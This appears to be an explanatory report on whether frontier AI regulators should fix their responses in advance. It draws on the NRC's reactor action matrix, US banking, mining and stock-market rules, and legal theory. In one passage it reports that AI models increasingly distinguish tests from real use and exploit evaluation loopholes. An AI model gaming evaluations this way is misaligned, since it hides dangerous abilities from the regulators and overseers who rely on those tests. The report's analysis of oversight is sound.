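# Predetermined escalation rules versus regulatory discretion for frontier AI oversight

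## What does it mean to fix a regulator's response in advance?

A predetermined escalation rule is a regulator's published commitment to respond to a given event or measurement with a specific, stronger action. The alternative is discretion, where the regulator decides in each case whether and how to respond. Regulators of banks, mines and stock markets use both, usually in combination. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has based its treatment of each reactor on a published table called the action matrix. This table is a possible model for governments now working out how to oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

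An escalation rule sets in advance what officials must do if, for example, an AI company reports that its newest model can give an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. The company could have looked up that response before training the model. If officials have discretion instead, they still have to decide what to do after the report arrives, perhaps within days and relying on the company's own account of the facts.

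### Rules, standards and triggers

A road law can forbid driving above 65 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving faster than is reasonable. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses this pair to distinguish rules from standards. The numerical limit is a rule, and a driver who does 66 has broken it whatever the circumstances. The reasonableness law is a standard, and a judge has to look into the driving conditions to decide whether someone has broken it. Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the difference is one of timing, since lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency settles the content of a standard afterwards.

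A rule can be complex. A speed limit that varies with the hour, the vehicle and the rain is still a rule if drivers can work out the limit before they set off. Writers on AI often say "principle" where lawyers say "standard". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test their models under a specified protocol.

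Korobkin describes a rule as a definite legal result that follows from one or more "triggering facts". In regulation, the trigger is the measured event or value that sets off a response, such as a radar reading above 65. Escalation means the response grows stronger as matters get worse. For example, a driver is fined for going slightly over the limit but loses their licence for going far over it.

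A 65 mph speed limit uses speed as a measurable proxy for the risk lawmakers want to reduce, and the fit is never perfect. The limit is overinclusive when it prohibits a careful driver from doing 70 on an empty, dry road, and underinclusive when it allows someone to do 60 in thick fog.

### The trigger and the response are separate choices

Fixing a regulator's response in advance is a separate decision from fixing what triggers it, though arguments about rules and discretion often conflate the two. A legislature can fix only the trigger, only the response, both, or neither, and US practice offers an example of each. The stock market example below comes from *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a Securities and Exchange Commission page for investors. The other three come from the U.S. Code, the banking example from *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* and the two mining examples from *Title 30—Mineral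 Lands and Mining § 817* and the section that follows it.

| | Fixed response | Open response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | A 20% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day closes US stock markets until the next day | When a bank's capital is significantly below the required minimum, its regulator must choose one or more measures from a long list |
| Open trigger | A mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order people out of the area | The Secretary of Labor may sue a mine operator over a pattern of violations that the Secretary judges to be a continuing hazard |

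Stock market halts leave the least to judgment, because no official has to decide whether the panic is justified. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The exchanges calculate the exact trigger points each day from the previous day's close.

The banking statute fits both cells of the table's top row. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. A bank whose capital drops below the required level must submit a plan for restoring it, generally within 45 days, and may not expand its total assets in the meantime. These consequences follow automatically. If the bank is *significantly* below the level, the regulator must take further action, but it can choose which. Its options include forcing a sale of new shares, limiting the interest paid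 on deposits, dismissing directors, ordering the sale of a subsidiary, and any other action that it thinks would work better.

In mine safety, the judgment comes earlier. Congress let inspectors decide whether a danger is imminent, but an inspector who finds one must order a withdrawal, which lasts until an inspector determines that the danger has passed. An inspector who doesn't want to close part of a mine can therefore avoid the mandatory response by not making the finding. When the trigger is fixed but the response is open, a company can openly cross the line and meet only a mild reaction. A full escalation rule requires both a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and many schemes that people describe as rule-based fix only one.

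### Judgment inside a fixed rule

Even a scheme with numbers on both sides leaves people with decisions to make. The banking statute does so in at least three places. First, regulators set most of the capital levels, may add new measures of capital, and may drop a measure that Congress specified if the other banking agencies agree. Second, a regulator may let a bank with assets under $300 million average its accounts weekly instead of daily. Third, regulators can grant exceptions. For example, a bank normally may not buy back its own shares if the purchase would leave it short of capital, but its regulator can allow the purchase if the bank issues at least as much new stock and ends up in better financial shape.

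AI companies currently make much of the judgment about what to measure and how. Toner and Fist, who summarized expert workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, warned of developers "grading their own homework" when they run the safety tests that decide how much oversight they get. A regulator bound to a strict table of responses could still depend on someone else's choice of test.

For these reasons Korobkin treats rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum. If judges occasionally excuse a speeding driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit remains a rule. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it becomes a standard, even though the sign still shows a number. A standard can also become a rule. A law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments is a standard, but if one court decides that an apartment without heating fails the test and later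 courts treat that decision as binding, the law becomes a rule on heating. Knowing that a regulator "has a rule" therefore tells a reader fairly little, because how often officials depart from it and who does the measuring matter about as much as the text.

### Frontier AI and the possible responses to it

Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing systems. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer medical questions and plan a trip. Toner and Fist point out that people use "frontier" to mean either the models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, or every model above some level of risk. A law that used the risk-based sense would cover more and more companies, because it would in time include models years behind the leaders.

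Most of the developers are large or well-funded firms. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) also lists the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and systems from France, Canada and South Korea.

How companies build these models determines where a regulator can step in. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, a developer first collects a very large amount of text, images and other data. It then runs "pre-training", in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips work for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from the data. The developer then trains the model further for particular uses, combines it with other software and deploys it. Companies release some models to the public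 and use others only internally, and outsiders know very little about the internal ones.

A regulator needs a trigger that is available when it wants to act, which is difficult for AI. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which a company can estimate beforehand. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A capability threshold depends instead on what the model can do, which is closer to what regulators care about. But capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so Schuett and colleagues see little sense in basing pre-training duties on them. Compute, however, is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They therefore regard a compute threshold as a first filter. Developers above it have to assess their model's risks, and the result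 determines whether further duties apply.

The responses can range from mild to severe. At the mild end, a regulator asks questions. Toner and Fist thought a realistic place to start was a registry where developers report their training compute, test results and security practices. A regulator can go further and inspect companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that companies could keep auditable records of changes to their systems and give regulators periodic access, with set escalation procedures for when a company reports certain capabilities or levels of risk. Corrective orders are more severe than inspection, and might require a company to fix weak security or monitor users for misuse. The most severe step is to block a model's release or halt its training, which a government could do through a licensing system or by direct order.

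The most severe responses are largely missing at present. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also stress that some decisions are irreversible and so have to be controlled beforehand. One example is releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once strangers have downloaded them, an order to withdraw the model achieves very little.

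Companies have written similar commitments for themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. Some take an "if-then" form, in which the company commits to certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Most such commitments remain voluntary, though some governments have begun to write parts of them into law.

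### The case against each approach

People who distrust discretion worry that officials may treat two companies differently on the same facts, or go easy on one because a minister wants it to succeed. They also worry about regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. This can happen without bribery, because a regulator that gets most of its information from the companies it oversees can come to see things their way. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments rely on AI companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

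When a response is fixed in advance, officials don't have to win an argument for it during a crisis. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point with stock exchanges, which set their trading-halt thresholds in calm conditions so that nobody would have to choose them in a panic. The comparison is useful but limited, because someone still has to write the rules, and Toner and Fist warn that powerful incumbents could capture the design of AI regulation. Fixing the response in advance gives lobbyists less opportunity to influence individual cases but more reason to influence the drafting.

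The opposite worry is that a measurement will decide the response against the judgment of the person on the spot. This happened in a case that came before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears disputes under the mine safety law. An inspector had ordered miners out because methane had passed 1.5% in one of the mine's air passages. The inspector believed that a regulation required the order at that level, but testified that 1.5% was not in itself an imminent danger. The judge who first heard the case also saw no imminent danger in the ordinary sense. The order may still have been a sensible precaution, since the inspector also said that the mine was very gassy and that concentrations could rise quickly.

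Methane is easy to measure and doesn't change in response to being measured, whereas companies can change their behavior to avoid a threshold. Toner and Fist recall that when US authorities required financial institutions to report transactions above $10,000, many people and businesses split large payments into smaller ones. They expect AI developers to be similarly creative in how they count compute. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A capability threshold would then fail to trigger when it was needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what ought to draw scrutiny and what can be measured. That seems right, and for AI the gap between the two is still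 large.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A legislature that wrote a capability threshold into law today could lock in a test that the next generation of models will recognize as a test. If it waited for a better test, a dangerous model could arrive before officials had any prior commitment to act on.

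## Why did the nuclear regulator adopt an action matrix, and how does it work?

Before 2000, a company running a US nuclear plant could not reliably tell how close it was to serious trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Senior officials met twice a year to discuss the plants that worried them and put some on a public Watch List, but they had no precise criteria for choosing which ones. The action matrix replaced most of that discussion with counting. The number and severity of a plant's problems determine its column in the matrix, and each column has its own inspection, meeting and sign-off requirements.

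### Scores, meetings and the Watch List

In its early years the NRC inspected plants and punished violations but did little to assess a plant's overall performance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, staff began to grade every plant once every 12 to 24 months, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024). They graded plants in seven areas at first and later in four (operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support).

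In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the NRC responded by creating the Senior Management Meeting. There, managers from headquarters and the four regional offices reviewed the weaker plants and chose how to respond. They could send an operator a letter about declining performance or put the plant on the Watch List for closer oversight. In the worst cases, a plant that had shut down could restart only with the approval of the commissioners, the five presidential appointees who head the agency.

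A listed plant usually faced a meeting with the commissioners and a shutdown of one to two years to fix its problems. The NRC thinks this cost possibly $250 million to $500 million in the dollars of the time. Almost all of that came from the shutdown, though being listed also hurt companies in the financial markets.

The NRC's own history supports most of the critics' case. Many people outside the agency found the process subjective and impossible to predict or repeat, and regions treated their plants very differently. The administrators of the four regional offices could veto the meeting's decisions, and when they did, the result sometimes didn't match the data on the plant.

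### Too slow for Congress, too unpredictable for industry

In 1997 two senators, Joseph Lieberman and Joseph Biden, asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), why some plants had declined so badly under NRC oversight. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) examined three plants with long records of uncorrected problems. The NRC put Salem, in New Jersey, on its Watch List only after the operator had shut the plant down. It added Millstone, in Connecticut, years after first recognizing the plant's problems. It never added Cooper, in Nebraska, although the operator shut that plant down in 1994 over safety deficiencies.

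One episode at Millstone shows how the NRC could use its discretion. In 1993, workers made about 30 attempts over 74 days to fix a leak in a high-pressure steam line without shutting down the reactor. The NRC's senior inspector at the site recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled the inspector because they saw no regulatory basis for a shutdown. The repairs made the leak worse, and the reactor had to shut down anyway. The NRC later fined the operator $237,500 and called the event "egregious". A former head of the NRC's staff told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown if he had known.

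Plants on the list didn't always recover quickly either. The list held 14 plants in May 1997, and 41 plants, or 37% of the national total, had been on it at some point in the previous 11 years. Two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama had been on it for ten years. GAO thought the NRC tolerated problems because it trusted the plants' backup safety systems and believed operators' promises to improve.

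Utility executives complained that they didn't know what put a plant on the list or what would get it off. GAO wanted the NRC to be tougher and companies wanted it to be more predictable, but both complaints had a lot to do with the missing criteria. Without a defined threshold, NRC managers could keep delaying action, and operators couldn't tell when they would act. A published threshold could satisfy both sides, though they might disagree about where to set it.

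### The Arthur Andersen study

In June 1996 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to look for indicators that could show whether a plant belonged on the Watch List. The staff hired the consulting firm Arthur Andersen, which read the record of the senior managers' meetings from 1992 to 1996 and held more than 30 interviews with NRC officials, inspectors and utility executives. The staff presented the results at a public meeting in February 1997 (*Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators*).

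The consultants found no plant that had been listed wrongly, but they did find problems with how managers reached their decisions and with which plants they left off the list. Regional administrators dominated the discussion. Managers gave a lot of weight to an operator's reorganizations and improvement plans, which two observers could easily judge differently, and very little to the performance indicators the NRC had collected for years.

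To show what a more mechanical process would have done, the team built a simple model with nine indicators. Seven were existing NRC indicators, and the other two were the number of allegations about a plant and the dollar value of its fines. A plant scored a "hit" for each indicator that was more than twice the industry average in a quarter. The model added up the hits over four quarters, so the highest possible score was 36. The industry average was about five or six.

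A plant the consultants called Plant A had an average score or better until 1991, when its score rose to 16. Under the model's criteria, the operator would have received a warning letter in 1992 and the plant would have joined the Watch List in 1993. The NRC did not list it until January 1996. GAO reported that the consultants also found ten unlisted plants whose indicators resembled those of listed ones. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan had asked staff about one plant with poor numbers that the managers had never listed. The staff told him that it limped along but hadn't had an event.

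The people presenting the model acknowledged that it had clear weaknesses. Because it compared plants with the industry average, a plant's score could worsen only because other plants had improved. A reactor that is already off can't have an emergency shutdown, so closing a plant improved part of its score. Two plants on the Watch List had problems that the indicators alone would have missed. The team had picked the four-quarter window arbitrarily and hadn't tested how much the results depended on it. The study is good evidence that the NRC had usable data and ignored much of it, but weaker evidence that a formula would have chosen better overall.

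Arthur Andersen recommended a "rebuttable presumption", in which the indicators would establish an initial case for action and managers could then argue against it. In *Staff Action Plan to Improve the Senior Management Meeting Process*, Callan (1997), the head of the NRC's staff, promised to develop criteria for this. He also wanted indicators that operators couldn't manipulate and that would reveal a decline before a serious event. But he didn't want managers at the meeting to agree with the NRC's other assessments every time, because fresh perspectives would sometimes lead them to a different conclusion.

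### An industry proposal becomes the national system

The NRC's staff proposed its own replacement for the assessment process in March 1998. Staff would score each inspection finding by its safety significance, add up the scores and compare the totals with thresholds. The commissioners disliked the numerical scoring, the color-coded performance ratings and what they saw as the use of enforcement to drive the assessment. They agreed only to ask for public comment.

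Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had drafted a different plan. It was built around three things that protect the public: barriers that hold in radioactive material, the avoidance of events that challenge those barriers, and safety systems that work when needed. Objective indicators would measure each of these, and thresholds would divide performance into bands. In the top band, the operator would deal with its own problems. In the next, the regulator would respond. Performance below that would be unacceptable. According to the NRC history, these bands became the columns of the action matrix.

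The basic structure of the matrix came from the companies it governs, including the idea of a zone in which they can expect no extra attention. After the NRC held a four-day public workshop in the fall of 1998, groups of its staff worked out the indicators, thresholds and inspections, in frequent contact with the industry and the public. The final design kept the color coding that the commissioners had questioned.

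From May 30 to November 27, 1999, the NRC piloted the new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, at two sites in each of its four regions. Salem and Cooper, two of the plants in GAO's report, took part. The NRC wanted to learn whether the components worked efficiently, which procedures needed changing and, "to the extent possible", whether the process was effective. Six months can't have shown much about effectiveness, since Plant A's decline had lasted for years. The process took effect at every operating commercial plant on April 2, 2000.

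### What the NRC counts

The matrix uses performance indicators, which are numbers that operators send to the NRC about three weeks after each quarter ends, and inspection findings, which are deficiencies that NRC inspectors record. Each indicator and finding gets one of four colors. For a finding, Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high.

Each input also belongs to one of seven "cornerstones" of safety. These are events that could start an accident, systems that limit an accident, barriers against the release of radioactive material, emergency preparedness, workers' radiation exposure, the public's radiation exposure, and security. The NRC groups the cornerstones into three "strategic performance areas", such as reactor safety.

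A White, Yellow or Red input normally stays in the count until the operator passes a follow-up inspection, so an operator can't simply wait for a bad number to improve. If a White indicator returns to Green before the inspection, the NRC opens a White finding in its place. The staff also tries not to count one failure twice. If a pump breakdown leads to a White finding and also pushes an indicator into White, the staff recalculates the indicator without the breakdown and counts it only if it would still be White.

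### The five columns

The matrix appears in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual. The table below follows the October 2024 edition.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Meeting and sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All inputs are Green | Baseline program only | No special meeting; a branch chief or division director signs the yearly assessment letter |
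| 2. Regulatory Response | One or two White inputs in a strategic performance area | Baseline plus procedure 95001 | A branch chief or division director meets the operator; a division director signs |
| 3. Degraded Performance | Three or more White inputs in one cornerstone, one Yellow input, or three White inputs in one strategic performance area | Baseline plus procedure 95002 | The regional administrator or a delegate meets senior managers; the regional administrator signs |
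| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | One Red input, two or more Yellow inputs, two or more degraded cornerstones, or a repetitive degraded cornerstone | Baseline plus procedure 95003 | The NRC's top staff official or a delegate meets senior managers, who also meet the commissioners; the regional administrator signs |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks "reasonable assurance" that the operator can or will protect the public | Special oversight of a closed plant | The top staff official or a delegate, and the commissioners, meet senior managers |

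The NRC replaced this edition on May 14, 2026, so the table shows the combinations that applied before that date. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-022* (2026) lists revised criteria for entering Columns 2, 3 and 4, and a revised treatment of White findings that operators identify themselves. The change followed a wider overhaul in March 2026. Together with related measures, that overhaul cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC kept the seven cornerstones and three strategic areas, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

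A plant in Column 1 gets the baseline inspections that every plant gets, and the NRC leaves the operator to fix any deficiencies through its own program. In Column 2, the operator has to find the cause of the problem, and inspectors check its analysis and repairs. The reason, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017), is that one or two White inputs look like isolated faults.

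By Column 3, the NRC suspects a broader problem. Inspectors no longer rely on the operator's account of how far the problem extends, but investigate it themselves. The operator must consider whether its safety culture contributed, a requirement the NRC added after the corrosion of Davis-Besse's reactor vessel head. If a plant stays in the column for three years, the commissioners may invite its operator to explain why.

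A plant can enter Column 4 immediately after a single Red input, or by having a "repetitive degraded cornerstone". A cornerstone is "degraded" when it has at least three White inputs or one Yellow. It becomes "repetitive degraded" when it stays degraded for more than five consecutive quarters and the plant has one more White input, in any cornerstone, during that time. Once a plant is in Column 4, the NRC expects the operator to bring in a third party to assess its safety culture and to meet the commissioners, normally within six months. The regional office also issues a confirmatory action letter, which records what the operator has promised to do. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors have verified the required work, even if it has no White, Yellow or Red inputs left.

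A plant in Column 5 may not operate, and the NRC must order it to shut down. The matrix also has an unnumbered column for plants already shut down with performance problems. A separate NRC panel oversees these plants.

A plant's column depends on how its problems cluster as well as how many it has. Under the 2024 criteria, a plant with two White inputs in reactor safety and two in another strategic area would stay in Column 2, while three in reactor safety alone would put it in Column 3. The NRC uses concentration as a proxy for deeper management failures, which it can't measure directly.

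### A plant moves from Column 2 to Column 3

In the manual's worked example, set in 2023, a plant has one White finding in the first quarter and two more White inputs in the same cornerstone in the third quarter.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White inputs counted | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Column | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Inspection | 95001 due | 95001 due | 95001 completed, 95002 now due | 95002 due |

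During the third quarter the operator passes inspection 95001, and the NRC closes the original finding. By then the two new inputs have started. An input counts from the first day of the quarter in which it starts, so all three count as being in effect on July 1. Three White inputs in one cornerstone put the operator in Column 3, and it now faces the more demanding inspection 95002.

In the fourth quarter only two White inputs remain, which would normally put the plant in Column 2, but it stays in Column 3 until it passes inspection 95002. If the two new problems had started on October 1, after the first finding had closed, the plant would never have had three White inputs at once and would have stayed in Column 2. A difference of a few weeks can therefore change how much scrutiny an operator gets, which is a familiar drawback of fixed thresholds.

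Findings can also count retroactively. The NRC may take months to settle a finding's color, but the finding then counts from the quarter in which inspectors first presented it to the operator as an apparent violation. In another of the manual's examples, a plant appears to be in Column 2 until late in the second quarter, when the NRC finalizes a White finding from a March inspection. The plant then moves to Column 3, effective January 1.

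### Who decides how many White inputs are too many?

People chose the numbers in the matrix, and the NRC has changed several of them. Originally, two White inputs were enough to degrade a cornerstone. The NRC treated two Whites as equal to one Yellow, but nobody had documented a technical basis for this. Staff declined to raise the number to three in 2003. In 2015 they calculated the risks, reviewed past inspections, and concluded that three Whites were closer to one Yellow. The commissioners approved the change that December, after operators had faced a tougher inspection at two Whites for over 15 years.

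By 2011, a cornerstone had to be degraded for more than four quarters to count as a repetitive degraded cornerstone. Regional offices reported that they struggled to finish their inspections within that time, so in 2014 the staff extended the period to more than five quarters. This also gave operators another quarter before they could be moved to Column 4. The staff decided that the change didn't need the commissioners' approval.

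The matrix binds the NRC, but the NRC can rewrite it. Each new edition comes with a public revision history, so outsiders can see when a threshold changed and often why. Under the Watch List, people outside the senior managers' meetings could not see such changes.

### Where judgment survives

The staff first exercises judgment before the matrix applies, when it decides what an inspector has found. A problem such as a leaking valve gets a color only after someone rates its importance, and that color can determine the plant's column in the matrix. The operator can appeal, but the finding counts in the meantime. In June 2026 the NRC tried to narrow this discretion by adding numerical thresholds and set questions for deciding whether a deficiency is more than minor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

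Staff can also leave some findings out of the count, mainly old design flaws that the operator discovered through a voluntary effort. A regional division director can exclude such a flaw, after conferring with headquarters, if the operator corrects it promptly, routine checks probably wouldn't have caught it, and it doesn't reflect current performance. Inspectors still follow up on the flaw, but it doesn't combine with other problems to move the plant into a higher column. Without this exception, operators would have a reason not to look for old mistakes.

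Once the inputs are settled, Columns 2 and 3 come close to a full escalation rule, with a fixed trigger and a largely fixed response. Column 4 has a fixed trigger but leaves much of the response open, like the US banking law's treatment of banks that are significantly short of capital. The NRC must carry out the inspection, but the only regulatory action it has to take is issuing the confirmatory action letter. It may also demand information under its formal powers or issue an order, which can go as far as a shutdown. Each quarter, officials must consider whether to go further and must record their decision.

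In Column 5, by contrast, the shutdown order is mandatory, but only after officials have decided that performance is unacceptable, much like the mine inspector's "imminent danger". Officials have no numerical threshold for that decision, only examples such as multiple serious violations, a loss of confidence that the operator can run the plant as designed, or management that repeatedly fails to stop earlier problems from recurring. The NRC expects a plant to pass through Column 4 first but doesn't require it.

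While designing the matrix, the NRC's staff tried to write objective criteria for Column 5 but couldn't find adequate measures. They concluded that whether a plant belongs there "must remain a subjective decision" by senior managers. As a result, the NRC has committed itself most firmly to its mildest responses. An operator can predict an extra inspection almost exactly, but not a forced shutdown, which would cost it far more. Under the old system, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once by 1997, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987.

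### How the NRC departs from its own table

The designers of the matrix didn't want it to be "excessively rigid", and the NRC can respond more or less strongly than a column prescribes. It calls this a deviation and reserves it for rare cases, such as an unusual type of finding that the rating system wasn't designed for and that would otherwise get the wrong level of attention. A deviation changes the response but leaves the plant in the column its inputs put it in, so the public record of its performance stays the same.

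The procedure in the 2024 edition runs as follows:

1. The regional office writes a memorandum that summarizes the plant's problems, the response that the matrix requires, the response that the office wants instead, and its reasons.
2. The office sends a draft to the headquarters branch that manages the assessment program, which may comment.
3. The regional administrator sends the memorandum to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who must agree to it.
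4. The memorandum goes to the NRC's top staff official, the executive director for operations, who alone can approve it and who must inform the commissioners.
5. The NRC sends the operator a letter with the signed memorandum attached, and then publishes both.
6. Senior managers review the deviation at their annual meeting, and the executive director discusses it in a yearly briefing to the commissioners.
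7. The regional office and headquarters write up what caused the deviation and whether the NRC should change its guidance.

The commissioners gave the executive director this power soon after the matrix took effect, partly to keep decisions consistent across the agency. Under the Watch List, regional administrators could override a collective decision, and the reasons might never become public. Now they have to request an exception in writing, and if the director grants it, anyone can read their argument.

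These safeguards apply only to what the NRC counts as a deviation, which excludes several kinds of extra oversight. Inspectors can widen a follow-up inspection if an operator isn't taking the expected steps. For up to two years after a plant leaves Column 4, the regional office can continue some of the stricter oversight, including up to 200 hours of extra inspection. The NRC also doesn't need a deviation to investigate a technical problem that the operator's performance didn't cause. When a chemical reaction degraded the concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the NRC added inspections without using the deviation procedure, though its guidance called for the assessment letters to explain the extra work.

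## When does theory favour fixing the response in advance?

The NRC applies its matrix to about a hundred reactors every quarter, or roughly 400 times a year. A regulator of frontier AI might deal with five companies and ten major models a year. Whether a rule is worth writing depends partly on the number of cases, but also on how well the rule fits them and whether the regulator would carry out its threats without one.

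### How many cases justify a rule?

A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because someone has to work out in advance what it should require. A standard postpones that work. Each company then pays lawyers to guess how officials will judge its plans, and the officials have to think the question through whenever it comes up. Kaplow built his economic comparison on this difference. It implies that a rule pays once there are enough cases to share the extra drafting cost:

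*break-even number of cases = extra cost of drafting the rule ÷ saving per case*

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government wants to fix what happens when a model fails a test for helping to build biological weapons. Writing the rule costs $6 million more than writing a standard, because experts have to check that the test works and agree on a threshold. Each time the question arises, the rule saves the company and the agency a combined $400,000, so it breaks even at 15 cases. If five developers each release two major models a year, and each release raises the question once, the rule has to last 18 months before going out of date to break even.

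| Useful life of the rule | Cases | Total saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | $4 million | $2 million loss |
| 18 months | 15 | $6 million | Break-even |
| 3 years | 30 | $12 million | $6 million gain |

The same rule would pay for itself in about two weeks at the NRC's 400 cases a year. The AI regulator could do better by revising the rule instead of replacing it. If a yearly update cost $2 million and kept the rule useful, the regulator would break even after two years and gain $2 million a year after that.

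The comparison assumes that officials applying a standard decide every case from scratch. If their first decision settles the next five, the standard takes less work to apply, and more cases must arise before a rule saves work overall. Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

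For frontier AI, this second effect could matter much more than the cost of drafting. A rule would be worth far more than $6 million if it led one developer to hold back one dangerous model, but it could also do far more than $6 million in damage if it needlessly blocked a very useful one. The small number of cases is therefore only a weak argument against a rule if the rule leads to better decisions.

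### Rules that give the wrong answer

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that officials follow even in cases it fits badly. One example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some older people to drive who won't. An official who gave licenses to mature fifteen-year-olds might serve the purpose of the law better, but would be treating the age limit as a rule of thumb. On this account, having a rule means accepting some wrong results.

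A rule that covers too much is easier to correct than one that covers too little. If a restaurant has a sign that forbids dogs, the owner can let in a guide dog without much controversy. Turning away a customer's pig is a bigger step, because the sign doesn't mention pigs. Schauer notes that officials seem to claim more power when they extend a rule than when they decline to apply it, though he adds that this depends on how bad one thinks wrongful action is compared with wrongful inaction. Similarly, an AI regulator could excuse a harmless model above a compute threshold more easily than it could impose duties on a dangerous model below it. A legislature that worries more about missing dangerous models than about burdening harmless ones therefore has reason to set the threshold low and let officials grant exemptions.

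Errors can also multiply after a rule is written. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that changing circumstances can make a rule outdated, and that people can defeat its purpose while following its wording. Both problems are worse when the technology changes quickly and the regulated companies have good lawyers.

Schauer thinks American law mostly avoids the extremes by giving rules presumptive force. An official applies the rule unless a quick look turns up something that clearly counts against it, and does not decide afresh each time how much weight the rule deserves. Officials who reassess their own role will usually decide that they should have more power, so a legal system may want to train them not to. The NRC's deviation procedure gives the action matrix similar force.

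### How precise should a rule be?

Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. More detail can reduce the errors Schauer describes, but it also has drawbacks. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* breaks precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone agrees on what its words mean, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

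His example is the retirement of airline pilots. US regulators at the time barred anyone from flying commercial airplanes after turning 60. Everybody understood the rule, but it grounded healthy pilots and possibly left some unfit younger ones in the air. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" of an accident sounds closer to the rule's purpose, but people would interpret it very differently. Regulators could instead publish tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. These might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they would be difficult to use.

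Adding exceptions to a fixed rule, such as a ban on pilots over sixty, doesn't remove the problem. If regulators exempt pilots who are "reasonably healthy", they have to argue about what that means. They could instead exempt those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, but that test, though clear, doesn't measure whether someone can fly safely. AI regulators face much the same choice between a compute threshold, a ban on unreasonable risk and a long set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

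Diver recommends comparing the total costs of each version of a rule, including evasion, wrong results, drafting and enforcement, so the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. Clear rules are valuable when people can easily conceal a violation, as with unsafe shipments of hazardous chemicals, or when an agency has to process many disputes. Flexible or intricate rules make more sense when mistakes would do great harm. For frontier AI, there are reasons for both approaches, because companies can hide what they do with internal models and a wrong decision in either direction could do great damage.

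He also noticed that lawmakers tend to define offenses more precisely than penalties. The right penalty depends on what the violator gained, how likely it was to get caught and what the penalty is meant to achieve, so two companies that did the same thing may deserve different treatment. Officials also apply penalty rules less often than the rules that define offenses, so making them precise saves less. The exceptions are agencies with many cases and widely scattered inspectors. The mine safety agency, for example, had detailed penalty rules.

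Licensing rules tend to be vague for similar reasons, since officials have to predict future conduct, often in a few large and complicated cases. A decision to block a frontier model has all of these features, so on Diver's reasoning it is poorly suited to a fixed response. His account also fits the action matrix, which has exact criteria for extra inspections but none for a forced shutdown.

### Can principles give more certainty than rules?

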